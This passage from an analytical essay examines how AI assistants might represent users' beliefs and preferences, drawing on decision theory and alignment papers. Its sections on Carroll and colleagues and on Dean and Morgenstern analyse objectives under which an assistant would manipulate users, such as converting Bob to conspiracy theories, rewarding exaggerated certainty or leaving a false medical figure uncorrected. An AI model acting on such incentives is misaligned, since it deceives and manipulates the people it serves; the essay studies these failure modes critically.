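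The obvious fix is to store Ruth's weights and beliefs separately. There may be only a few weights, because she may care about only a few things in a treatment, such as the chance of a cure, the side effects and the cost. But she can be wrong about any of these for any treatment, so the number of beliefs grows with the number of treatments. A short vector is therefore a more plausible model of her weights than of her beliefs.

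### Why choices cannot separate beliefs from utilities

Even a large number of choices may not reveal whether a belief or a preference has changed. Ruth and Martin's different choices when offered treatment C would reveal this only because the example assumes that a given outcome is equally good or bad whatever else is true. Side effects, for instance, are a loss of 6 for Martin whether or not A cures him. In reality, he might tolerate nausea if he were getting better and resent it if he were not.

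The general formula allows for this. Let s stand for a possible state of the world, μ(s) for the person's probability that it is the true one, and f(s) for what option f gives them in that state. Then

expected utility of f = the sum over all s of μ(s) · u_s(f(s)).

The subscript on u means that the same outcome can have different utilities in different states of the world. Economists call such utilities state-dependent.

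There are two possible states, one where A works and one where it fails. A person with beliefs (0.8, 0.2) and utilities (u₁, u₂) values an option at 0.8u₁ + 0.2u₂. A person with beliefs (0.5, 0.5) and utilities (u₁, u₂/4) values it at 0.5u₁ + 0.125u₂, which is 0.625 times as much. This factor is the same for every option, so the two people rank all options alike and make the same choices.

Offering bets doesn't distinguish the two people either. Suppose each can choose between £1 if A works and £4 if A fails. Both will be indifferent. One thinks A has an 80% chance of working and values a pound equally in both cases, so the options are worth 0.8 × 1 and 0.2 × 4. The other thinks the chances are even but values a pound only a quarter as much if A fails, so the options are worth 0.5 × 1 and 0.5 × 4 × ¼.

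*Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) gives the general version. If we replace the beliefs μ with any other beliefs μ′ that give every state some probability, and multiply the utilities in each state s by μ(s)/μ′(s), every option keeps its expected utility. Even a complete record of someone's choices is therefore compatible with all such beliefs. (Matrix factorisation has arbitrary coordinates for the same reason, since one factor can grow while the other shrinks.) The usual response is to assume that utilities don't depend on the state. Leonard Savage's theory of subjective probability makes this assumption, and he wrote to Robert Aumann that "the problem is serious, but I am willing to live with it".

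Tsakas points out that the ambiguity is harmless if we only want to predict further choices among the same bets. Whether it is harmless for an assistant depends on what the assistant tells people. Suppose both people see a test result that is twice as likely if A works as if it fails. Each doubles the odds that A works, from 4:1 to 8:1 and from 1:1 to 2:1. The weights on u₁ and u₂ are now in the ratio 8:1 for both, so they still make the same choices as each other. But if a doctor instead tells them that the chance is 0.5 and both accept it, the person who believed 0.8 now gives u₁ and u₂ equal weight, while the other person's weights stay at 4:1. Their choices can now differ. An assistant that states and corrects figures therefore has to know each person's combination of belief and utility, even if its only purpose is to predict what people will choose.

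### Identifying a belief through a proxy

Tsakas proposes a way to measure a belief without assuming that utilities are the same in every state. His example is a woman whose paralysed husband may recover within a year. Money is worth more to her if he recovers and they can spend it together, so her bets on his recovery don't reveal how likely she thinks it is.

Suppose the husband is in a drug trial, with an equal chance of getting the drug or a placebo. The trial group is what Tsakas calls a proxy. The wife cares a great deal whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which group he was in. Researchers can therefore use ordinary methods, such as paying her for accuracy, to find out how likely she thinks it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't.

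Her answers might be 0.80 and 0.40. She knows how the trial works, so overall she must believe that he has a 0.50 chance of having the drug. If x is her probability that he recovers, then 0.80x + 0.40(1 − x) = 0.50, so x is 0.25. That figure includes the chance that the drug will help him. Her probability that he has the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.05. Dividing this by the 0.50 chance of the placebo gives 0.10, her probability that he recovers without the drug.

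In the example, she is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. An analyst who made the usual assumption, that money is worth the same to her whether or not he recovers, would infer that she thinks recovery 90 per cent likely. She actually thinks it 10 per cent likely, so a dollar must be worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers. The numbers are invented, but they show how large an error this assumption can cause. Once her belief is known, her choices also determine her utilities, up to a common scale and a constant in each state.

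A proxy has to meet four conditions. The person must have no stake in it once the state of the world is known. Some event involving the proxy must leave their original belief unchanged, as the placebo does. They must accept a known probability for the proxy. Finally, their beliefs about the proxy must differ enough between states. With two states, the wife's two answers must differ, since otherwise any value of x would fit. Tsakas proves that, given the first three conditions, the fourth is necessary and sufficient for identifying the belief.

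An assistant could in principle do this with Ruth and Martin after they have switched to B. Suppose that half of all patients carry a gene variant that makes A more likely to work and has no other effect, and that neither Ruth nor Martin knows whether they carry it. The assistant asks each of them how likely they are to carry it if A works for them, and how likely if A fails. If Ruth answers 0.85 and 0.35, her belief that A works is 0.3. If Martin answers 0.55 and 0.30, his is 0.8. Their answers reveal a difference in belief that their choices between A and B did not show.

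But these questions are hard to ask in a conversation. They are about how likely the gene is given the result, and people easily mistake them for questions about how well A works in carriers. Small errors also matter. If Martin rounds 0.55 up to 0.6, his estimated belief falls from 0.8 to 0.67, and if he rounds it down to 0.5, the estimate rises to 1. An assistant doesn't normally pay its users for accurate answers, and it may never learn how the treatment turned out. It would also need a suitable proxy for every belief it measured.

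The earlier *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities* (Tsakas, 2022) argues that a proxy is almost always available, because the analyst can make one out of evidence of uncertain reliability. The wife hears that a doctor has predicted recovery, and that there is a 50 per cent chance that the doctor is a charlatan whose predictions are pure noise. An assistant could easily write such a message, but someone who thinks recovery unlikely may take a hopeful prediction as a sign that the doctor is a charlatan, and so no longer accept the 50 per cent figure that the calculation needs. It would also be hard to defend an assistant that deliberately showed sick people predictions that might be worthless.

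### People who do not maximise expected utility

Both of Tsakas's papers assume that people choose whatever has the highest expected utility. The earlier paper allows for people who don't update their beliefs by the rules of probability, but needs extra data on how they do update. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that the ambiguity becomes much worse if we drop the assumption of rational choice altogether.

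Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a combination of a reward function, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a planner, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's reasoning, biases and errors. Ruth's false belief belongs in her planner, and Martin's dislike of side effects belongs in his reward function. They then suppose that an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, and ask what the observer could infer about the reward function.

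A user's reward function can't be inferred from behaviour alone, because for any behaviour and any reward function there is a planner that connects them. One such planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. An assistant that picks a reward function to act on therefore can't rule out causing at least half of the greatest loss it could cause.

A planner like that seems absurd, and scientists usually exclude absurd explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this doesn't work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation. These three explanations of Ruth's behaviour are all about as short as a plain description of it:

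- She wants nothing, and her planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- She wants to do exactly what she does at each moment, and she does it.
- She wants to avoid doing exactly what she does at each moment, and she always picks the worst option by her own standards.

A sensible account has to be longer, because it also specifies which of Ruth's actions are mistakes, and her behaviour doesn't contain that information. Even if we found it, reversing both its parts would give a rival of almost the same length, in which Ruth wants to stay ill but systematically acts against that goal. These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language that gives the sensible account a very short name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim them only for reasonable languages, and they argue for that part semi-formally.

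The forum post *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* points out that if two theories of gravity will always make the same predictions, we can use either. The same is true of Ruth's reward functions if we only want to predict her behaviour. But if we want to help her, it matters whether she wants to recover or to stay ill.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring preferences requires normative assumptions, which observation alone can't supply. This is less discouraging given their observation that people regularly judge one another to be irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share some of these assumptions. Some are uncontroversial, such as doctors' assumption that patients generally want to get better. Assumptions about what counts as a mistake are harder. If a patient refuses A out of dread of nausea, somebody has to decide whether the patient is misjudging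 the nausea or simply cares a great deal about avoiding it.

### What counts as a change of preference

Economists and philosophers have disagreed about this for decades. At one extreme, Stigler and Becker (1977) propose in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* that economists treat tastes as stable over time and similar between people, and explain every change in behaviour by changes in prices and incomes, broadly understood.

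Stigler and Becker's best-known example is music. They suggest that people tend to want more good music as they hear more of it, even though their tastes stay the same. In their account, people want musical appreciation, which they produce from listening time and skill. Listening builds the skill, so an hour of music yields more appreciation than it used to, and people listen more. With heroin, each dose instead reduces the user's capacity for euphoria, so the user may take increasing amounts even as the euphoria declines.

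They treat advertising similarly. An advertisement makes people believe, rightly or wrongly, that a product delivers more of what they already want, which lowers the price they think they are paying for each unit of it. Ruth fits this account well, because her idea of the price changes while her tastes stay the same. If A costs £80, she first thinks she is paying £100 per expected cure (80 / 0.8). After the assistant's mistake, she thinks she is paying £267.

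Stigler and Becker would keep looking for an explanation of Martin's choice other than a change in taste. Perhaps he has started a demanding job, so a day of nausea now means more lost work. They accept that their thesis can't be proved directly, and ask readers to judge it by how much it explains. Its weakness is that an economist can always suppose that some unobserved skill or cost has changed. But it suggests a user state in which tastes stay constant while beliefs and skills change, and a preference vector leaves out both beliefs and skills. On this view, a programmer who comes to like terse replies has learned to get more out of them.

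Dietrich and List (2011) object that standard theories of rational choice don't allow for genuine changes of preference, and they offer a model in which preferences can change without new information. In this model, a person's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate them, and the preferences change when a property starts or stops mattering. This describes Martin well, because he has always known about A's side effects but they now matter to him. It is also the theory closest to a preference vector, whose coordinates work like weights on properties. A preference vector is a reasonable model of Martin, though it doesn't represent Ruth well.

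Bradley (2009), in *Becker's thesis and three models of preference change*, compares models that allow progressively more to change. In the most restrictive one, a person's preferences change only because they gain information. The next also lets their underlying beliefs shift, building on the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's rule for evidence that leaves people uncertain. Under this rule, if Ruth thinks it 60 per cent likely that the assistant's figure is right, she should put the chance that A works at 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.5. Her affinity for A is then 4, and she still switches to B. Only Bradley's most general model allows for Martin as described, because it also lets a person's fundamental desires change.

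Bradley (2007), in *The kinematics of belief and desire*, treats a change of preference as a judgement, in which a person makes up their mind, rather than a mechanical result of fixed desires and new information. Grüne-Yanoff (2013), in *Preference change and conservatism*, criticises this approach as unrealistic and argues that it neglects an important way in which preferences change.

These theories differ most over cases between Ruth's and Martin's. Suppose the assistant had described the nausea to Martin in vivid detail, without telling him any new facts. Stigler and Becker could say that he learned what the side effects are like, while Dietrich and List could say that the description made them matter to him. An assistant's designer may find it more useful to ask what would reverse the change. If accurate information would reverse it, the state should include the belief that the information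 corrects; otherwise, it should include a changed weight. This test separates users who will respond differently to the next message, though it doesn't settle the philosophical question.

### Putting everything into one cognitive state

Another option is not to separate beliefs from preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) does this with a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process has a set of world states, a set of actions the system can take, a rule for how actions change the state, and one reward function that scores what happens. The dynamic version adds the person's cognitive state θ, which includes everything internal that affects the person's evaluations, such as preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and the system's actions can change θ as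 well as the world.

Carroll and colleagues combine these things because current methods for learning reward functions can't separate them. These methods usually assume that people know all the relevant facts and choose the better option most of the time, with random errors. As a result, they may infer that an unskilled chess player is trying to lose, or that people want the clickbait they click on. Carroll and colleagues therefore think it more accurate to say that these methods learn a person's cognitive state, rather than the person's preferences.

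The paper distinguishes beliefs from preferences, and its appendix says that a change caused only by new beliefs about the world should generally not count as a change in the reward function. But excluding such changes requires a method that can recognise them. Until there is one, the model treats any change that the best available method can't otherwise explain as a reward change.

In the model, the next cognitive state depends on the current one, the state of the world and the system's action. If we identify Ruth's and Martin's cognitive states by their reward functions in the treatment example, then after the switch both are in the state that assigns a reward of 2 to A and 5 to B, and the model predicts that the correction will affect them equally. To predict what happens, the model must include either two cognitive states with the same reward function or a record of what the assistant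 told each of them. The definition allows either, but a system that learned θ only from people's evaluations of A and B would not detect the difference between Ruth and Martin.

Even a complete θ doesn't determine which of a person's successive evaluations an assistant should try to satisfy. In one of Carroll and colleagues' examples, an AI system can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. Bob initially rates this at −100, but once he believes the theories, he rates further exposure at +100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it has more than two steps. Most people would object, but Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can look desirable in a different story with the same numbers. For example, a patient might hate hearing that she is wrong about her treatment and later be grateful for it. The model doesn't represent whether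 the system has deceived someone or corrected them.

### The cost of rewarding unchanged preferences

One way to stop a system from manipulating people is to reward it for leaving their preferences alone. Dean and Morgenstern study such an objective for recommenders. At each step, the reward is p_t · p₀, the inner product of the user's current and starting preference vectors. Both vectors have length one, so the reward is 1 if the user's preferences haven't changed and less otherwise.

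Suppose Ruth read the false 0.3 figure on a website before she used the assistant. If we treat A and B as perpendicular items, her vector is her affinities for them, scaled to length one. Her affinities start at (2, 5), which gives the vector (0.37, 0.93). If the assistant corrects her, her affinities become (7, 5), her vector becomes (0.81, 0.58), and the reward falls to about 0.84. If it says nothing, the reward stays at 1. Over 100 further turns, the assistant earns about 16 fewer points if it corrects her.

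If the assistant itself gave her the false figure after the starting point, the result reverses. Leaving her misinformed now gives a reward of 0.84 a turn, and correcting her restores it to 1. The same true statement can therefore lower or raise the reward, depending on when the false belief arrived. Dean and Morgenstern also show that, if the available items are varied enough, a suitable random mix of them keeps a user's preferences roughly constant. This seems harmless for films, but for Ruth it would mean balancing any good evidence for A with something that put her off it.

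Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives, and several of them have the same problem. In the next table, Ruth again starts out believing the false figure. The assistant can say nothing, correct her, or exaggerate by telling her that A is certain to work. She then takes the treatment she prefers, and the objective scores her choice before anyone knows how it turns out.

| Whose evaluation counts | Says nothing (Ruth takes B) | Corrects her to 0.8 (Ruth takes A) | Claims certainty (Ruth takes A) |
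|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth before the conversation | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Ruth when she chooses | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| Ruth with correct beliefs | 5 | 7 | 7 |

An objective based on Ruth's initial evaluation favours silence. So does one based on the evaluations she would have had without the assistant, unless she would have found the right figure anyway. Carroll and colleagues also propose an objective that permits a policy only if, in every cognitive state the person could reach, they would rate it at least as highly as doing nothing. This also rules out the correction, because the misinformed Ruth rates A at 2 and B at 5.

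Using Ruth's evaluation at the time she chooses allows the correction but rewards exaggeration even more. Only the evaluation she would make with correct beliefs favours the correction without giving exaggeration a higher score, and even that gives both the same score when they lead to the same treatment. To stop the assistant from lying, the designer would have to value accurate beliefs for their own sake.

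Carroll and colleagues mention that outcomes could be evaluated under correct beliefs, but stress that this too involves a choice about values. Someone must also know which beliefs are correct. Clinical trials can supply a figure for A, but there may be no such evidence to check a user's belief that their sister resents them.

The stationary objective could be fixed by applying it only to the user's weights. Ruth's weights stay at (10, −1) throughout, so the assistant would not be penalized for correcting her, but it would still be penalized for pushing Martin from (10, −1) to (10, −6). This fix works only if the system can separate weights from beliefs.

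### Asking for reasons

Unlike a recommender that sees only ratings, an assistant can ask users why they chose something. Ruth would presumably say that she chose B because A works only 30 per cent of the time, and Martin that he chose it because of A's side effects. The assistant could then ask both whether they would take A if it worked 80 per cent of the time. Ruth would say yes and Martin would say no. These questions are far easier than questions about a gene, and in a case like this the answers would probably show whether a user's preference or belief had changed.

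Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to such answers too, because talking is also behaviour and a perverse enough planner could produce any answer. But we can avoid the problem with the mild assumption that people's explanations of their choices are usually some guide to what they want and believe.

It is less clear how reliably a user's stated reason shows whether their preference or their belief changed. Martin may find it less embarrassing to say that A isn't effective enough than to admit that he is afraid of nausea. Ruth may have wanted to avoid A all along and used the 0.3 figure as an excuse. Tsakas lists motivated reasoning among the settings in which people have a stake in what is true, which are also the settings where their beliefs are hardest to measure. Asking Ruth whether the side effects bother her may also start her worrying about them.

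People's explanations for a change of mind are probably most reliable when a single recent fact caused it. After a long conversation full of claims, people may not know which one changed their mind. To address such limits, Carroll and colleagues consider either modeling people's biases and correcting for them, or making sure people are fully informed and calm so they can give unbiased answers. They doubt that either can be done perfectly.

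Researchers could measure how accurately people explain why they changed their choice. They could have volunteers choose between imaginary treatments, give some a false success rate and others a vivid account of the side effects, and ask those who switch why they did. Then they could correct the false figure. If people's reasons are accurate, those who cited the figure should mostly switch back, and those who cited the side effects should not.

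Even then, a person who doesn't switch back may have been right about their reasons. They may still half believe the false figure, or the choice it led them to make may have changed their preferences. Suppose Ruth spends six months on B before the assistant corrects its mistake. In that time she reads other B patients' accounts of why they avoided A, and the amount she subtracts for A's side effects rises from 1 to 4. When she learns that A works with probability 0.8, she believes it, but her affinity for A is now 8 − 4 = 4, and she stays with B.

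## What is lost when a conversation is reduced to item affinities?

Priya and Leo each have £5,000 in the bank and a loan of the same size. Each asks an assistant whether to pay off the loan or keep the savings. Both lean slightly towards saving, putting the chance that repaying is better at 0.4. The assistant recommends repaying, because the loan costs 7 per cent a year and the savings account pays only 4.

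Priya checks the explanation with a calculator. The loan costs her £350 a year, and the savings would earn £200. She would regret repaying only if she needed the cash in an emergency, which she thinks has a one in seven chance. She now puts the chance that repaying is better at 6/7, or 0.86. Leo skips the explanation. He thinks the assistant is right about such questions nine times out of ten, so its advice multiplies his odds by nine, from 2:3 to 6:1, which is also a probability of 0.86. Both decide to repay at the end of the month.

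Before then, the assistant tells each of them that an £80 coat will cost £60 with 15 per cent off. Both notice that the answer should be £68 and now think the assistant is right about money only 55 per cent of the time. Priya's view of the loan doesn't change, because she based it on her own sums. Leo's odds become 2:3 multiplied by 55:45, a probability of 0.45. When the assistant offers to draft a letter to the lender, Priya accepts and Leo declines.

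| Chance that repaying is better | Priya | Leo |
|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| After the advice | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| After the mistake about the coat | 0.86 | 0.45 |

If a user's affinity for a plan is the probability they assign to it being the better one, Priya and Leo had identical affinities for the plans before the mistake. Assuming they also liked the same kinds of reply, their affinity vectors would be identical, so a vector of affinities is not a sufficient state. Storing beliefs and preferences separately was enough for the two patients in the treatment example, but it isn't enough here, because Priya and Leo want the same things, hold the same belief with the same confidence, and trust the assistant equally. They differ only in what the belief is based on.

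### Why relabelling the coordinates does not help

*Predictive Holonomy and Minimal Completion of Coarse Dynamics* (2026) gives an exact form of the test. Two histories are equivalent if, for every possible sequence of later messages, each sequence of responses has the same probability after both histories. The smallest state that still predicts perfectly records only which group of equivalent histories a history belongs to. Any other exact state must also distinguish histories from different groups. Priya's and Leo's histories belong to different groups but have the same vector.

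Rotating the vector, stretching it or passing it through a neural network can't separate them, since identical inputs give identical outputs. *Causal-fate dynamics of unrealized influence* (2026) proves more generally that if two histories lead to the same present state, but the same later inputs then produce different outcomes, an exact state has to retain some information about the past that the present state lacks. So a company that keeps only the vectors and deletes the transcripts can't work out later which users had checked the advice without asking them.

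We can treat each affinity as the result of a test in which the system shows an item and observes the reaction. *Hilbert Space Embeddings of Predictive State Representations* (2013) describes models whose state consists entirely of predictions for such tests, including tests that take several steps. Priya and Leo give the same results on every one-message test, so their affinities match, but they differ on a two-message test in which the assistant first makes a mistake and then offers to draft the letter.

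With 100 kinds of message, there are 10,000 two-message tests and a million three-message tests. The state may not need all of them. In these models, the predictions for a core set of tests determine the predictions for all the others, and that set may be small. But affinities for single items are not a core set for Priya and Leo, however many items the list includes.

### Five things that equal affinities can hide

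A user's reasons for a belief matter even if the assistant never makes a mistake. If the savings account starts paying 8 per cent, Priya can see that her reason for repaying no longer holds. Leo never read that the advice depended on the two interest rates, so he may keep repaying. Priya can also work out what to do about her next loan, whereas Leo will have to ask again. Anyone judging whether the assistant has left its users better informed should therefore treat the two cases differently. Keeping track of reasons takes a lot of space, because each of 50 beliefs could support any of the other 49, which makes 2,450 possible links.

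People's goals often depend on conditions. Mina would quite like to move to Leeds and rates the move at 0.4 whether or not her partner finds work there. Theo rates it at 1 if his partner finds work there and −1 if she doesn't. He thinks she has a 70 per cent chance, so his affinity for the move is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, the same as Mina's. If neither partner then finds work in Leeds, Mina's affinity stays at 0.4 but Theo's falls to −1. An assistant that had stored only the 0.4 could keep finding Theo flats in Leeds after he no longer wanted to move.

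Some goals are about the user's own later requests. In an example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Her current affinities show that she wants the fast food, but not that she had asked the assistant to refuse such requests. An assistant that keeps only these affinities can't weigh her two requests against each other.

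Affinities also fail to separate ability from inclination. Two programmers might both like getting finished code and both like the idea of completing an outline themselves, but only one knows enough to do it. When the assistant sends an outline, that programmer finishes it, while the other gives up and rates the reply badly. A system that stores only affinities will record the low rating as a dislike of outlines and go back to sending finished code, so the weaker programmer misses out on practice, as people did in the experiments with fractions and the Python library.

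Users with the same affinities can also differ in their attitudes to themselves. Vera and Sol both write short stories and dislike criticism equally. Vera thinks her stories are good and the critics are wrong, while Sol thinks he has no talent and the critics have noticed. If a magazine rejects them both, Vera may send her story elsewhere and Sol may stop writing. Self-image also affects how reliable a user's approval is as evidence. Carroll and colleagues imagine a therapy chatbot trained to satisfy the initial preferences of a user called Charlie. If Charlie at first endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would otherwise have come to question them.

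Trust determines how far later messages move the user. One simple model is

new belief = old belief + g × (claim − old belief),

where g is between 0 and 1 and is larger for users who trust the assistant more. Two people both think there is a 0.2 chance that a used car is sound, and the assistant tells each of them three times that it certainly is. With g at 0.5, the first person's belief rises to 0.6, 0.8 and then 0.9. With g at 0.1, the second person's reaches only 0.42. The taste models described earlier have a similar quantity, the step size, but they usually treat it as a fixed property of the user. If a visible mistake can lower it, it has to be part of the state.

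The trust people report may not be the same as g, because in the experiment on imagined conflicts, a label that raised trust in the adviser didn't make people easier to sway. Even a perfect measure of trust would not show whether a change in trust was good for the user. That also requires measuring the assistant's accuracy, since becoming less trusting is an improvement if the assistant is often wrong but a loss if it is nearly always right.

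### Concepts the user did not have before

An assistant can also introduce ideas that its user has never considered. Standard Bayesian theory has no rule for this, because it describes learning as ruling out possibilities that a person already has in mind. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2010) models learning that expands the set of possibilities.

One way to model what a person considers possible is to combine the actions they know about with the consequences they can imagine. Each possibility assigns one consequence to every action. Someone comparing two savings plans, each of which can pay off or fail, has 2² = 4 possibilities. If the assistant mentions a third consequence, that a plan can freeze withdrawals, there are 3² = 9. If it mentions a third plan instead, there are 2³ = 8.

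Under Karni and Vierø's rule, the probabilities of the old possibilities keep their ratios when new ones are added. If the four old possibilities had probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and the user now gives the five new ones 0.2 in total, the old ones shrink to 0.32, 0.24, 0.16 and 0.08. They also assume that the person's ranking of gambles over familiar consequences stays the same. A designer could use this rule to extend a user's vector by adding coordinates and rescaling the old ones. But as Chakravarty, Kelsey and Teitelbaum (2021) note in *Reverse Bayesianism and Act Independence*, the rule doesn't fully determine the revised probabilities. In the savings example, it doesn't determine the new possibilities' total of 0.2 or how to divide that total among them.

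The ratios between the old probabilities may not stay the same either. Steele and Stefánsson's *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness* gives the example of someone who sees their partner enter their best friend's house on an evening when the partner was supposedly working late. The person concludes that the two are having an affair. Then another friend suggests that the pair may be planning a surprise birthday party, which had not occurred to the person. This makes an affair less likely relative to a warm friendship, although the person had already considered both. If the probabilities were 0.8 and 0.2 before, they might now be 0.3 and 0.7, and it would be strange to call that change irrational.

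In another of their examples, someone doesn't know which film a cinema is showing and thinks a thriller and a comedy equally likely. They then realise that the difficulty of the film's language also matters, since it will be in French or German and they speak both badly. They think the cinema's owner prefers simple things, and they associate simple language with thrillers. Suppose they put the chance of simple language at 0.8, and the chance of a thriller at 0.7 if the language is simple and 0.3 if it is difficult. The chance of a thriller is now 0.56 + 0.06 = 0.62, up from 0.5, so a distinction they had never drawn has changed their view on a question they had already considered.

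Defenders of the rule could say that in such cases the person first becomes aware of the new possibility, which leaves the old ratios unchanged, and then learns something from it. Steele and Stefánsson reply that nothing seems to prompt the second step. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, also divides the process in two, and argues that a theory of how awareness changes has to come before any rule for the probabilities. Schipper (2025) shows that someone who isn't fully confident in their original probabilities may replace them with a different set on becoming aware of something new, and so may appear to break the rule even though they applied it to each set.

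Steele and Stefánsson insist that there is no clear boundary between the beliefs that a new concept affects and those it doesn't. This matters to a designer because a system that adds a coordinate for the concept may also need to re-estimate the old ones.

A designer who knows more than the user could include the coordinate from the start and set it to zero until the user meets the concept. This is reasonable for ideas that many other people already have, such as frozen withdrawals. Steele and Stefánsson consider a similar approach, in which the modeller gives zero probability to whatever the person is unaware of. They reject it because they want to describe the person's point of view, but accept that it may be warranted in other applications.

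Starting a user's coordinate for an unfamiliar concept at zero causes problems, though. Under biased assimilation, an item moves the user in proportion to their affinity for it. If all of the item's other coordinates are zero, the user's affinity is also zero, and repeated exposure has no effect. Similarly, Bayes' rule never raises a probability of zero. A zero also doesn't distinguish a user who has never heard of an idea from one who knows it and doesn't care. The system would need a separate record of which concepts each user has, and it could not prepare a coordinate in advance for an idea that first arises in the user's own conversation.

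### Experiences that a conversation cannot supply

The philosopher L. A. Paul (2019), in *Précis of “Transformative Experience”*, describes a more radical kind of change, which she calls a transformative experience. It teaches someone what a new kind of experience is like, which they couldn't have learned any other way, and changes what they fundamentally care about. Her best-known real-life example is having a first child. Before the child is born, the person can't know what being a parent will be like for them or which of their preferences will change.

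Paul holds that descriptions are not enough to teach someone what it is like to have a child. If so, an assistant can't give a childless user that knowledge by talking, and asking more questions won't reveal how the user would value something they can't yet imagine. But an assistant can influence whether they have a child. If they do, the largest change in the user would happen outside the conversation, and the vector estimated beforehand might represent them poorly when they return.

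Steele and Stefánsson (2022), in *Transformative experience, awareness growth and the limits of rational planning*, interpret these cases as growth in awareness that the person can anticipate. A new parent might discover a kind of tiredness that still lets them function, or find that their child's sociability affects how much they enjoy the child's company. Before becoming a parent, they can group everything they can't specify under "something else" and value it by asking how a better-informed but otherwise unchanged version of themselves would judge it. If they think there is a 60 per cent chance that their better-informed self would value parenthood at 10 and a 40 per cent chance of −5, its value to them now is 6 − 2 = 4.

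One coordinate could store that 4. Steele and Stefánsson use the calculation to argue, against Paul, that people can choose rationally in such cases. The number may be enough for a single decision, but it is much less useful for predicting what a parent will say about childcare, money or sleep. The calculation also assumes that as the person's awareness grows, nothing else changes that would make their later judgement less reliable. Steele and Stefánsson accept that their principle may rarely apply.

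An assistant might still predict the outcome better than the user can, because it can draw on records of other people who became parents. Paul's argument is about what the person can know from their own point of view, so it doesn't rule out someone else forecasting their later ratings. The accuracy of such forecasts would have to be tested.

### Repairing the vector one coordinate at a time

A defender of short vectors could fairly reply that adding a coordinate would easily repair each of these failures. For Priya and Leo, the coordinate would measure how far the belief about the loan depends on the assistant's word. It would be 0 for Priya and 1 for Leo, and it would predict what each does after the mistake. Theo's case needs a coordinate for his condition, and the case of the two programmers needs one for skill. The reply is a good one because no particular pair of users can show that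 every short vector fails.

But the designer has to know which coordinate to add before the message that makes it matter arrives. A coordinate for whether the user checked the advice separates Priya from Leo, but not from someone who also checked it and wants to clear the loan before applying for a mortgage. If the savings rate rises to 8 per cent, Priya loses her reason to repay, but the other person still has one. Leo may also have checked the assistant's advice on diet and taken its word on tax, so the system needs a separate entry for each piece of advice, and the vector grows with the conversation.

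The repair works best for quantities that apply to many messages and that designers can name in advance. General trust in the assistant and skill in a particular programming language are plausible examples. The repair works worst for the reasons behind individual beliefs and for concepts that come up during the conversation.

Adding coordinates also doesn't determine how to evaluate a change in preferences. A state could record how Bob rated being shown conspiracy theories both before and after he came to believe them, but the designer would still have to decide which rating should count.

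### When a deliberately simple model is enough

A more ambitious defence is that a model never has to predict everything. *Descriptive History Representations* (2025) uses a definition that makes this precise. Let f be a quantity that depends on the history and on the system's future behaviour. A summary is f-sufficient if f can still be computed when the summary replaces the history. If f is the plan each user would choose today, the vector of affinities is f-sufficient for Priya and Leo, and the rest of their conversations is irrelevant. The vector is not f-sufficient if f is the plan they would choose after a visible mistake.

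The summary doesn't have to be exact either. *Near Optimal Approximations and Finite Memory Policies for POMDPs with Continuous Spaces* (2024) studies lossy ways of compressing a history, with provable limits on how much worse the resulting decisions can be. An informal version of this argument makes the short vector much easier to defend. If one conversation in 100 contains a visible mistake and half of all users are like Leo, the vector's prediction is wrong by 0.41 for one user in 200. The average error is about 0.002, which most designers would accept.

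Simple models can also show what drives an effect, which more detailed models may obscure. Dean and colleagues illustrate their notation with a model of boredom in which the user's state is one number, their attention span. At each step, the attention span halves and then grows by the quality of the latest video, and viewing time is quality multiplied by attention span. If every video has quality q, the attention span settles at 2q and viewing time at 2q². Halving the quality therefore cuts viewing time to a quarter, because worse videos also shorten the viewer's attention span. The model is not a full account of a viewer, but it shows how a platform could underestimate the viewing time it loses by showing worse videos.

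Dean and colleagues add that a simple model is useful even when it is wrong. They cite Leqi and colleagues (2023), who tested one family of recommenders' assumption that the distribution of a person's enjoyment doesn't change, and found that it does. The vector of affinities predicts just as clearly that Priya and Leo will react alike to the mistake. A researcher who saw them react differently would learn that grounds matter.

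All of this holds only if the model is used for the purpose it was built for. Dean and colleagues also warn that designers often simplify the state to make it manageable, and that the system may then affect users in ways nobody foresaw. A company might build a vector that works well for choosing replies, then later cite it as evidence that its users haven't changed. The small average error is no protection here, because it is reassuring only if mistakes stay rare and scattered. If an update made the assistant bad at arithmetic, it would affect every user like Leo at once.

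A few numbers may also be enough to track one well-defined attitude. In the persuasion experiments, one number can represent a person's agreement with a policy, and adding a second for the rate at which the effect fades reproduces the fall in the average effect from 12.9 points to 1.9. But such a model can't show what happened to individuals. An average of 1.9 could mean that everyone kept a small part of the change, or that about 15 per cent of people kept all of it and the rest kept none.

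Forecasts of average drift can also fail when users' checking habits change. If 90 per cent of users check the assistant's advice, as Priya did, the average affinity for repaying after the mistake is 0.82. If only 10 per cent check, it is 0.49. Before the mistake the average is 0.86 in both cases, so the affinities at that point don't show which of the two populations the assistant is serving. A model fitted to past users will forecast the average well as long as the share who check stays the same. But that share may fall as people get used to a reliable assistant, and the model would then underestimate the reaction to the assistant's next mistake.

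## How do other representations of the user compare?

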